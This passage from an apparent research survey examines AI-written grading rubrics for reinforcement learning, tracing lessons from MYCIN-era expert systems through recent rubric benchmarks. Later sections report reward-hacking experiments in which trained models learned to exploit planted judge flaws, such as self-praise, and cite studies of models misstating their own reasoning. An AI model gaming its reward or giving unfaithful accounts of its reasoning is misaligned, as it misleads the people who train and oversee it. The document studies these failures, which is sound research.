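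The example shows how the method works, but it's a favourable one. Davis created the fault by deleting a rule from MYCIN and then put it back, and the program addresses the expert as "Dr. Davis". The paper doesn't measure whether rules written this way were better than rules from interviews. *Knowledge Engineering* describes the experiment as highly successful, but reports that the infectious-disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. Davis thought it best suited to the later stages of a project, when only a few rules are missing. Its suggestions also assumed that the existing rules were correct and typical, and Davis warned that when they weren't, it could persist with a wrong approach. The evidence for correcting errors in context is therefore mainly the judgement of people who built these systems, though Davis and d'Agapeyeff reached that judgement in quite different settings.

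### Rules without reasons

TEIRESIAS also made the expert record why a rule had been added, because MYCIN's experts had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make very little sense. In the example, the expert recorded that MYCIN had failed to conclude the category and so got the identity wrong. This explains what error the rule was meant to fix, but not the medical reasoning behind it.

Clancey ran into the same gap when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule contains none of this, so MYCIN could show a student the rule and when it applied, but not why it was right.

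The reasons behind a rule's structure were missing too. The rule on meningitis in alcoholics requires the patient to be over 17. The rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics and added the condition so that the program wouldn't ask about alcoholism in children. A newcomer could easily mistake it for a fact about the disease. Certainty factors also had more than one meaning. According to Clancey, they often combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment. A rubric weight can combine meanings in the same way, since an author model may weight a criterion heavily because it is essential to a good answer or because a mistake would be dangerous.

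MYCIN still performed well on ordinary cases, but it had trouble with unusual ones. A doctor who knows the reason for the tetracycline rule also knows when to break it, because an infection that could kill a child matters more than discoloured teeth. Clancey also describes a fungal form of meningitis that turned up unexpectedly in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally had to visit the San Joaquin Valley to catch it, but unusual winds had carried the organism to them. Working this out required an understanding of how the disease spreads, which MYCIN lacked.

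Changing the rules was difficult for the same reason. When Clancey reorganised them for a successor program, NEOMYCIN, he needed many hours with the people who had written them to find out what the conditions were for. The meaning of one term, "significance", had gradually widened to include both evidence of infection and a culture free of contamination. Nobody had needed to notice, because MYCIN still gave correct answers.

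Clancey found that a program that reasoned through every causal step behind a diagnosis would not necessarily diagnose better, because many of those steps cannot be checked directly in a patient. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he also claimed less for a rule's justification than he had before. He now saw it as a rationale that someone supplies afterwards, which helps later readers understand why the rule is there and improve it but doesn't prove the rule correct.

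Rubric training makes the omission harder to repair. Suppose an author model turns the tetracycline rule into the criterion "does not recommend tetracycline for a child under eight". It would penalise the right answer in the emergency that Clancey describes. Adding the reason to the rubric might help the judge make an exception, and it would help anyone who later revised the rubric. But the trainee receives only the score, so it would have to infer the reason from many scored answers, and it could do that only if the prompts included enough emergencies.

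### Justifications made for the occasion

Paul Compton and Robert Jansen drew a more radical conclusion from maintaining a medical expert system that interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. Whenever the system made a mistake, an expert explained what the right interpretation was and why. In their 1990 paper, *A Philosophical Basis for Knowledge Acquisition*, they argued that experts asked to explain a judgement always justify it rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification depends on the situation in which someone asks for it. An expert defending one diagnosis against a particular alternative will point to whatever separates the two, and will mention other features if the alternative changes.

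On this view, an expert's statement can be good for the case at hand and still make a bad general rule. The rule in Davis's example classifies an organism as Enterobacteriaceae if the patient has a primary blood infection, the sample came from a sterile site and the organism entered through the gut. Enterobacteriaceae are all gram-negative, but the rule doesn't require this, so it would also apply to an organism that had tested gram-positive. The omission made no difference in the case the expert was reviewing with TEIRESIAS, because that patient's organism was gram-negative.

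Compton and Jansen responded with a method called ripple-down rules, which attaches each correction to the context that prompted it. Gruber's program likewise tracked experts as they worked through a task, then prompted them to justify the decisions they had just made. In one experiment, a cardiac surgeon answered its questions about treating a patient with signs of heart disease. Both methods rely on people being better at defending a particular decision than at stating a general policy.

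A rubric for a single prompt is easier to get right than a general rule, because it only has to work for that prompt. But it has to work for every answer the trainee might give, including ones nobody had seen when the author model wrote it. Compton and Jansen's argument suggests that an author model working from two ranked answers, as in *OpenRubrics*, will mention what separates them and leave out any requirement that both met. If the trainee later stops meeting that requirement, the rubric won't penalise it. General principles also have an older problem, since a principle that explains a few examples may not hold for others.

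### Which of these problems does an author model share?

An author model removes much of the original bottleneck. It can write rubrics for as long as needed, and because it does the work of both expert and engineer, meaning can't get lost in conversation between the two. But its knowledge may still be incomplete or wrong, and what it writes down may still differ from what it uses when it judges an answer.

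A language model's fluency makes these faults harder to see. When Clancey's physicians hesitated, that was informative, but a model can immediately give a tidy rationale for almost any criterion, including a bad one. At least on subjects where its knowledge is limited, the model is less like those physicians than like the people in Burton and colleagues' study who wrote plausible rules for fields they knew nothing about.

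Experiments on language models have found gaps between stated and actual reasons that resemble those in people. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as children learn at school. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, presumably from the many explanations that people have written. The 1988 review warned of a similar problem with experts who described their work as a textbook would.

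Another Anthropic paper from 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The models often gave other reasons for their answers, much as the shoppers did for their choice of stockings.

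These experiments used sums and test questions, so they show that the gap exists but not how large it is when a model writes a rubric. In the more relevant DeepSeek experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge barely changed when it wrote its own principles. Its accuracy should have risen if the principles had captured something it wasn't already using, and fallen if they had been badly wrong and it had followed them. The model may have written reasonable principles and then judged much as it would have anyway, although gains on some answers could also have cancelled out losses on others.

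A specification can be correct without describing how its author thinks. A doctor who can't explain a diagnosis, for example, may still write an excellent checklist. But developers often choose an author model because it gives good answers or judges them well, and they expect the trainee to learn that skill from its rubrics. Anything the model judges by but doesn't write down will be missing from those rubrics.

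This is easy to test with a model, which can make far more comparisons than a doctor would agree to. A developer can have the model compare a thousand pairs of answers without a rubric, compare them again using only its written criteria, and examine the pairs on which the two verdicts differ. The developer can then do what Davis did, and show the author model a specific wrong verdict along with the criteria that produced it. But in TEIRESIAS, the process began when MYCIN listed its conclusions and a doctor said they were wrong. Where reward models take the doctor's place, as they did for medical prompts in *OpenRubrics*, correction can start only from an error that another AI system can recognise.

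## What do AI-written rubrics leave out?

We can see what an AI-written rubric omits by comparing it with one that people wrote for the same prompt. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 1,147 prompts, each with two answers and a record of which one people preferred. The AI judges in the study picked the preferred answer far more often with a human's rubric than with one they had written themselves. Studies of medicine, law, finance and scientific research have also found large gaps in AI-written rubrics, though some results are more favourable to the AI.

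### One judge, three conditions

Zhang and colleagues drew their pairs from three existing collections and kept only hard ones. A pair could qualify as hard if the prompt made several demands at once, if a judge would have to check the reasoning and not just the conclusion, or if the worse answer looked better because it was at least 1.5 times as long, more neatly formatted or more confident. The prompts cover general conversation, programming, science, instruction following and safety.

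Nine annotators wrote the human rubrics. For each one, two people wrote separate drafts from the prompt without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria that had consensus. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria cover needs that the prompt implies but doesn't state. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, should include rest breaks and accessible routes.

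Each judge chose between the two answers with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the prompt, and with the human rubric. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
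| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Replacing a judge's own rubric with one written by a human added 22 to 28 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 19 points from writing its own rubric, but the other judges gained less than 7.

The rubrics themselves caused some of the judges' errors, since people also did worse with the AI-written ones. Two people who judged 100 of the pairs were right 92% of the time with the human-written rubrics and only 61% of the time with rubrics that a Gemini model had written. On the same pairs, Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time, respectively.

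More computation didn't close the gap either. Sampling 32 rubrics instead of 4 took GPT-4o-mini from 48.0% to 46.8%, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the models refine their rubrics repeatedly changed the results by at most a point. Even a few human criteria helped much more. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, and 85.3% with eight. So a judge could use the missing criteria once somebody had written them down.

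### Counting the gaps

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many of the human criteria appeared in the AI-written rubrics. Suppose the human rubric has $M$ criteria, of which $H$ have a match in the AI's rubric. The AI's rubric has $K$ criteria, of which $U$ match nothing in the human one. Then

$$\text{recall} = \frac{H}{M} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{U}{K}$$

Two criteria match only if they check the same thing and would accept or reject essentially the same answers.

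Take the invented rubric from earlier for a two-year-old with vomiting and diarrhoea, and treat it as the human reference. Its four criteria are to recommend small sips of rehydration solution, list the signs of dehydration that call for urgent care, ask how long the illness has lasted, and not recommend loperamide. An AI might write these five:

| AI-written criterion | Does it match? |
|---|---|
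| Recommends small, frequent sips of oral rehydration solution | Yes |
| Does not recommend loperamide | Yes |
| Says when to get medical help | No, because it is vaguer than listing the signs of dehydration |
| Advises handwashing to protect the rest of the family | No, because the human rubric doesn't mention it |
| Uses short paragraphs | No |

Two of the four human criteria have a match, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the five AI criteria match nothing, so the hallucination rate is 3/5, or 60%. Of those three, one is vague, one is trivial, and the one about handwashing is good advice that the human left out. "Hallucination" is therefore a misleading name, since it usually means a model made something up. If the vague criterion counted as a match, recall would rise to 75% and the hallucination rate would fall to 40%.

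Across five published ways of prompting a model for a rubric, recall ranged from 26.3% to 53.8%. CheckEval, which starts from general criteria written by people, had the highest recall. Hallucination rates ranged from 54.1% to 76.2%, but much of this is probably due to the length of the rubrics. The method with the longest rubrics averaged about 15 criteria. If a rubric of that length matched all five criteria of a human rubric, one for one, the other ten would still count as hallucinations, for a rate of 67%. The method's actual rate was 72.6%.

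A separate rating better shows how much of the extra material is useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was to what the user wanted, and gave the lowest score to 17.9% of the AI-written criteria and 10.1% of the human-written ones. This suggests that AI-written rubrics have more padding, but that most of the unmatched criteria aren't useless.

Recall figures also depend heavily on what counts as a match. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, compared AI-written and physician-written rubrics for HealthBench prompts. Their score for overlap, which combines recall with the share of AI criteria that match, was about 0.5 when a model rated similarity on a scale. It fell as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically entail the other. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, build this dependence into their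 measure:

$$\text{Missed@}\tau = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}\, s(c_i, \hat c_j) < \tau\right]$$

An expert criterion counts as missed if its similarity to the closest AI criterion falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold can increase the number missed but never reduce it, so a claim that AI authors miss half of what people would require means little without the matching rule. The accuracy results are more reliable because they don't depend on matching AI criteria to expert ones.

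### Taking the request at face value

Some of the AI-written rubrics in *RubricBench* favoured the wrong answer. One prompt asked for Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to admit that this is unrealistic, say which queries it supports and write code for those. The AI's rubric treated "all the cases" as a requirement and added demands of its own, such as a particular software library. It favoured an answer that claimed to convert everything but managed only some queries. The human rubric favoured the other answer, which explained that full conversion wasn't feasible and proposed a limited version.

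In another case, the user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the answer to notice the missing rate, ask for it and not calculate from a guess. The AI's rubric checked the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% passed, and one that asked for the rate failed because it contained no number.

A third prompt asks for a detailed description of a named celebrity's headless body. The human rubric requires a refusal, while the AI's requires the gory details.

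In all three cases, the AI wrote its rubric as if the right response was to do what the user asked. The rubric omitted a check on whether the task was possible, whether the user had supplied enough information, or whether the model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues think AI authors also tend to miss needs the user doesn't state, such as the rest breaks on the walking tour.

The evidence for these omissions is strongest for refusals, because the paper reports results for safety prompts separately. Methods that used AI-written rubrics were right on 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, while methods that used human rubrics were right on 89% to 95%. Safety pairs make up only 7% of the collection, or about 80 pairs, but the difference is very large. For impossible tasks and missing information, the paper gives examples but no count. The claim about unstated needs is an interpretation of the low recall,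 as the researchers didn't measure recall separately for stated and unstated requirements.

The safety results also suggest that DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't consider refusal when judging unless a human-written rubric included it. The model was right on 33.8% of these pairs with no rubric, 31.3% with an AI-written one and 95.0% with a human-written one. If it had been applying a standard about refusal but leaving it out of the rubric, it should have done well without a rubric. In this case, asking the model to explain its judgements more fully probably wouldn't have recovered the missing criterion.

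### How much of the gap comes from the test?

The researchers selected pairs that mislead judges, and two of the seven judges did worse than guessing when they had no rubric. The 58% accuracy on these pairs is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary ones. The gap between AI-written and human rubrics is also likely to be smaller on ordinary pairs, where rewarding length or neat formatting will often favor the better answer anyway. But the judges saw the same pairs under every condition, so the pairs' difficulty alone can't explain why human rubrics worked so much better.

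A harder problem is that people supplied both the human rubrics and the preferences used to test them. In the savings example, someone could reasonably prefer an answer that assumes 3% and says so, because it gives the user a rough idea and is easy to correct. The human rubric rules this answer out. If the people who wrote the rubrics and the people who recorded the preferences share a convention that one should ask first, the human rubric scores better for matching that convention. The annotators wrote their rubrics without seeing the answers, so they couldn't copy the preferences directly, but the two groups could still share an outlook. Some of the 22 to 28 points may therefore measure how well a rubric predicts human taste, which is still useful to a developer who wants a model that people like.

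The author models also had only the prompt, whereas most production methods give them a good answer or some examples. *Rubricon* tested whether extra material helps on the same pairs. GPT-5.1 saw sample answers from a strong model while drafting the rubrics, then added and deleted criteria in two rounds. A weak model's answers were used only to test the criteria, since the strong model should meet a good criterion more often than the weak one. The resulting rubrics picked the preferred answer 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5.1 worked as an open-ended agent, with the same material and tools for running code, its rubrics reached 59.3%. These figures exclude pairs with nearly equal scores, so they aren't strictly comparable with the earlier table, but they are far below the 80s.

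### Comparisons with specialists' rubrics

For specialist subjects, researchers usually check whether an AI-written rubric ranks answers in the same order as an expert's rubric. *GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 700 prompts from medicine, finance, law and long research reports. Eight models answered each prompt, and the researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when unrelated and −1 when reversed. They repeated the comparison using only the three answers that the expert's rubric scored highest, and then on a separate set of professional tasks outside finance.

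| Author of the rubric | All eight answers | Top three answers | Other professional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.28 | 0.07 | −0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| GenRubric-14B | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The agreement is moderate when the answers differ widely in quality and weak among the best ones. Some of this drop is inevitable, since similar answers are harder to rank and three answers can be ordered in only a few ways. But reinforcement learning compares several attempts by the same model, which will usually be closer in quality than answers from eight different models. The lower figures may therefore be a better guide to how a rubric would perform in training.

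GenRubric-14B, a fairly small model trained to write rubrics, did better than much larger general models. It first learned from existing AI-written examples. Then, without human labels, it was rewarded when an answer written to satisfy one of its rubrics also scored well on other rubrics it had written for the same prompt. Models therefore seem able to improve at writing rubrics, and general ability isn't the only thing that matters. But if all of the model's rubrics for a prompt omit the same requirement, the reward can't reveal the omission.

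Dhole and Agichtein compared rubrics written by Qwen3-14B with physicians' rubrics from HealthBench. Working from the prompt alone, the model captured some of the general intent but not the clinical detail. It did better after the researchers showed it physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions. Qwen3-14B is a weak author, scoring only 0.18 in the *GenRubric* comparison, so its poor result is limited evidence about stronger models. The improvement is more informative and fits CheckEval's result, since in both cases the author model did better with some human criteria to start from.

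AI-written rubrics may work better for judging attempts to reproduce a published experiment. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared them with expert rubrics for this task. With the most helpful extra material, their scores agreed with those from the expert rubrics at close to the human baseline, but the similarity of their criteria to the experts' improved less. A rubric can therefore give roughly the right scores without containing the expert's criteria. The AI-written rubrics were also often too finely divided, too generous and poorly adapted to each paper's field.

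### Naming the topic without the answer

The result most favourable to AI-written rubrics comes from finance. *FinAutoRubric* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of generating rubrics on three sets of financial research questions with expert rubrics. It measured coverage, the share of expert criteria that the AI's rubric also contained. A looser measure counted an expert criterion as covered if the AI's criterion asked for the same thing, while a stricter one also required the same expected value. For example, if an expert's criterion requires an answer to put a company's debt at 3.2 times its earnings, the AI criterion "States the ratio of debt to earnings" would count under the looser measure but not the stricter one.

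On the looser measure, existing methods covered between 47% and 95% of the expert criteria. On the stricter measure, the best method was to ask the author model for a rubric in a single request, and it covered only 32.5%, 32.9% and 46.4% of the criteria on the three sets. The AI-written rubrics usually included the topics a good answer should discuss but often didn't state what it should conclude. A judge using such a rubric would have to work out the right figure itself or accept any plausible one. The method that covered the most topics did not have the highest agreement with experts, and one of the two methods that did well on the looser measure had the lowest agreement on all three sets.

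Lee and colleagues then built a system that researches the values. GPT-5.6 Sol writes the rubric, using web searches and code to find each expected figure, and Claude Opus 5 reopens the sources and repeats the calculations. Strict coverage rose to 60.8%, 40.7% and 80.8% on the three sets. Without the reviewing stages, it was 41.9% on the first set, so the reviewing helped considerably. In a blind comparison of 45 pairs of rubrics, each of three analysts preferred the AI-written ones significantly more often than the experts'.

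The analysts worked in-house, so their judgments are less independent than they sound. Experts also wrote the guidance the system follows and screened its library of reusable criteria, and the system calls for a human when it can't resolve a problem, so its rubrics are partly human work. Still, the expert rubrics contained confirmed errors, and the analysts rarely chose the expert rubrics on the set where the AI's rubrics agreed with them least. A mismatch can therefore be the expert's fault, which is another reason not to treat low recall as a direct measure of poor quality.

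### Finding gaps by looking at answers

*Rubricon* shows which kinds of revision help by measuring average agreement with expert rubrics after each step. It uses the same correlation as *GenRubric*, on four sets of professional, consumer and medical tasks. After GPT-5.1 wrote five drafts and the system chose one, agreement was 0.364. It was 0.362 after the system added good criteria from the other four drafts, and still 0.362 after it checked that the rubric covered every requirement stated in the prompt.

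The first real improvement came from using deliberately bad answers. A model writes an answer with faults the current rubric might overlook, and a separate reviewer, who sees the task and the answer but not the rubric, lists the defects. The system adds a criterion for any relevant defect the rubric doesn't already cover. This raised agreement to 0.388. A similar step, which looks for what is still missing from an answer written to satisfy the whole rubric, raised it to 0.395. Removing misleading criteria raised it to 0.408, and a second full round raised it to 0.428.

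Stated requirements evidently weren't the main thing missing, or checking for them would have helped more. The steps that did help start from a faulty or incomplete answer, as Davis's corrections to MYCIN did. This may also explain why refinement didn't help in *RubricBench*, where the models writing the rubrics saw the prompt but not the answers. But in these steps another language model, not a doctor, has to notice the fault. If it also assumes that every request deserves a full answer, it won't object to the 3% guess in the savings example. One of the deletion steps could make this worse, because it removes criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy, and a model might well treat asking for the interest rate as evasive. *Rubricon* recommends that human experts always review the finished rubrics.

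### Improving an answer that is already good

Ranking finished answers is only an indirect test of a rubric's value in training, where the trainee changes its answers to score higher. Skalnes and colleagues tested this more directly with newer models. GPT-5.6-Terra answered 105 HealthBench prompts, and Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B each wrote rubrics for them. GPT-5.6-Terra then edited each answer as little as possible so that it would pass every criterion in an AI-written rubric. The researchers measured how much closer this brought the answer to passing the physicians' rubric:

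$$Q = \frac{\text{physician criteria passed after the edit} - \text{physician criteria passed before}}{\text{physician criteria failed before}}$$

If an answer passes six of ten physician criteria before the edit and seven after it, $Q$ is 1/4, or 25%. Across all prompts, $Q$ was 11% for Opus 5's rubrics and statistically indistinguishable from zero for the other two authors' rubrics.

The researchers also edited the answers to fail every AI-written criterion. The answers then failed 55% to 70% of the physician criteria they had passed before. So the two kinds of rubric largely overlap on what makes an answer bad, but not on how to improve a good one.

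Edits for one criterion at a time show the same pattern. When GPT-5.6-Terra edited answers to fail AI-written criteria they had originally met, about half of those criteria had no effect on the score under the physicians' rubric. When it edited answers to pass criteria they hadn't met, 82% to 87% had no effect. AI authors and physicians both list the basics, which a strong model already gets right, but their lists have little else in common. Editing the answers to satisfy the physicians also did little to raise their scores on the AI-written rubrics. The experiment therefore shows that the AI authors and physicians disagree, but doesn't prove that the physicians were right about every point.

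This finding may be compatible with *RubricHub*, where training on AI-written rubrics raised a model's HealthBench score from 22.8 to 66.2. That model started out missing many of the basics, while GPT-5.6-Terra had far less to learn. The models that wrote *RubricHub*'s rubrics had also seen example answers, whereas those that wrote GPT-5.6-Terra's saw only the prompts. Unlike editing an answer, training can also teach habits that carry over to other prompts. The pattern did not appear when Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20 wrote the answers.

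If the pattern holds in training, the gaps in AI-written rubrics matter more as the model being trained improves. Almost any sensible rubric helps a weak model. But once a model meets the criteria that physicians would also include, most of the remaining reward comes from criteria that don't raise the physicians' score.

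## Why does a specification fail once a model is trained against it?

A set of rules can work on ordinary cases for years and still fail badly on a case its writers didn't anticipate. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) called expert systems *brittle* because they were hard to extend beyond their designers' original scope and usually gave no sign when a case fell outside it.

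McCarthy's example was the medical program MYCIN. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died long before then, because cholera drains the body of fluid. MYCIN had rules about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but no representation of illness or death. It failed more safely on Legionnaires' disease, which doctors came to understand only after MYCIN was finished. If a doctor entered the new bacterium, the program returned "unrecognized response", which didn't help the doctor but made the problem obvious.

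In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) blamed the brittleness of expert systems on a lack of general knowledge. When human specialists meet a case their expertise doesn't fit, they fall back on what they know about the world, including facts too obvious for an encyclopedia, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. Expert systems had no such knowledge, so the CYC project set out to spend a decade writing it down.

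Language models pick up much of this knowledge from text, so an author model has almost certainly learned that a cholera patient needs fluids. But that knowledge can affect the score only if the model writes it into the rubric. If the rubric lists the right antibiotic and dose but omits the fluids, a judge that applies the criteria as written will give MYCIN's advice full marks. McCarthy expected the doctor using MYCIN to realise that the diarrhoea needed treatment too, but in training no one checks the score before it is used to update the model.

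### From bad luck to pressure

A model trained against a specification produces odd cases itself, because training reinforces any answer that scores well, even for a reason the specification was never meant to reward. MYCIN, by contrast, was given an odd case only when a patient happened to have one. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out that a judge's mistakes only add noise when the answers are fixed, but a consistent mistake during training becomes an incentive.

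Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by planting flaws in a judge, which added 0.5 to the ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature: particular words, a fixed format, a blessing, or praise of itself. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical conversations and on instruction-following tasks, with one feature per run. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to produce the rewarded feature, and its ordinary score stalled or fell while its total reward kept rising. In the worst case, a model that learned to praise its own answers scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. The same training without the bonus raised the score to 47.4.

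The trainee began exploiting some flaws much sooner than others. On the instruction-following tasks, it took about 116 steps to start exploiting the favoured words and about 478 to start exploiting self-praise. Early in training, the feature was about equally common in successful and unsuccessful answers in the three runs where exploitation began soonest, but less common in successful answers in the two where it began latest. Six runs is not many, but the pattern suggests that a flaw can look harmless in existing answers and still be one of the first that training exploits.

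In the other two runs the trainee never exploited the flaw, perhaps because it produced the feature too rarely for training to reinforce it. A flawed specification can therefore fail in one training run but not in another.

### What happens to anything the score omits

The planted flaws rewarded something irrelevant. Omitting something relevant can do as much damage, and there is a theorem about when it will. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell describe the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, each with a lowest possible level $b_i$. A person's true utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for resources, so only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible, where the cost $C$ also rises with every attribute. The optimiser's score $\tilde U$ covers only the first $J$ attributes, with $J < L$:

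$$\max_s\; \tilde U(s_1, \dots, s_J) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(s) \le 0,\;\; s_i \ge b_i$$

If optimisation settles on a state $s^*$, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its lowest level, so $s^*_k = b_k$ for all $k > J$. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it would free resources, and using them on an attribute in the score would raise the score, so optimisation would not have settled.

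A second result is that true utility can fall without limit, as the minimum levels get lower, if and only if, for every $u$, the possible states with utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. This condition roughly means that endlessly increasing one attribute can't make up for endlessly decreasing another.

Suppose a model can divide 10 units of effort between an answer's completeness $c$ and its accuracy $a$, so $c + a \le 10$. The user's true utility is $\ln c + \ln a$, which means each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The rubric measures only completeness.

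| Completeness | Accuracy | Rubric score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |

The score rises in every row. At first the user benefits too, because unused effort can go into completeness. Once the effort budget runs out, every gain in completeness lowers accuracy. The user ends up slightly worse off than at the start if accuracy can't fall below 1, and much worse off if it can fall to 0.01. But if true utility were $c + a$, the user would lose nothing, because the total stays at 10 after the budget runs out.

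Whether language models meet these conditions is an empirical question. Completeness clearly competes with brevity, but it may not compete with accuracy, since a trainee that learns more medicine might become both more complete and more accurate. Real training also stops after a limited time, usually well before any quality reaches its minimum, and some methods penalise the trainee for changing too much. The theorem shows which way optimisation pushes the trainee, but not how quickly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that people can do better by revising the score as optimisation proceeds, much as some developers now update rubrics during training.

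### When the judge gives credit by mistake

In experiments with AI-written rubrics, answers also tend to get better and then worse while the reward keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science rubrics from *RubricHub*, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) for one pair of runs and a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) for another. A panel of three frontier models, whose scores were not used in training, graded the same answers with the same rubrics, so any gap between the judge's score and the panel's comes from the judge.

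To measure how much of the trainee's progress was real, the researchers looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the judge newly credits criterion $k$, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. If the judge newly credits criteria worth 10 points in total and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40%.

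| Prompts | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, the panel judged that nearly two-thirds of the trainee's apparent gains were not real. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the trainee's score with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close to that. Trainees with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak judge, so using a larger trainee did not solve the problem.

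The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the kind of mistake. In 36%, the judge accepted part of what a criterion required. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the right topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were almost the same. The most common specific mistake, at 33%, was to credit a criterion that required two things when the answer contained only one. *RubricHub*'s rules require author models to make each criterion assess only one thing, so some of these errors probably began with the author model.

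Frontier judges are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a warning sign that can be computed from the trainee alone. They had the trainee write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those same answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods move closer together as the trainee learns what the rubrics require. Under the weak judge, they stopped converging partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward rose almost to the end, so it provided no such warning.

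These tests also show that a model learns little of a rubric through training. Before any training, the model earned 75% of the available medical reward from the panel when it could read the criteria, but in the weak-judge run it never earned more than 38% without seeing them.

### When the judge is right and the answer is worse

A better judge can't penalise faults the rubric doesn't mention. On 500 medical prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the model trained under the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, and the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. Of the 432 prompts without ties, the panel preferred the trained model with the rubric but the untrained model without it on 304.

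The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had no rubric, but their instructions listed the five qualities and ranked a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. That favours the untrained model, whose answers averaged about 2,100 characters, compared with 5,800 after training. A patient might mind the length less than these judges did, but the drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions.

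The likely cause is that the rubrics gave most of their weight to what an answer includes and little to what it should avoid. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight went to *presence-based* criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to *absence-based* criteria, which require an answer to be free of something, such as errors or invented details. An author model can easily list the facts a good answer should include, but it can't list every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

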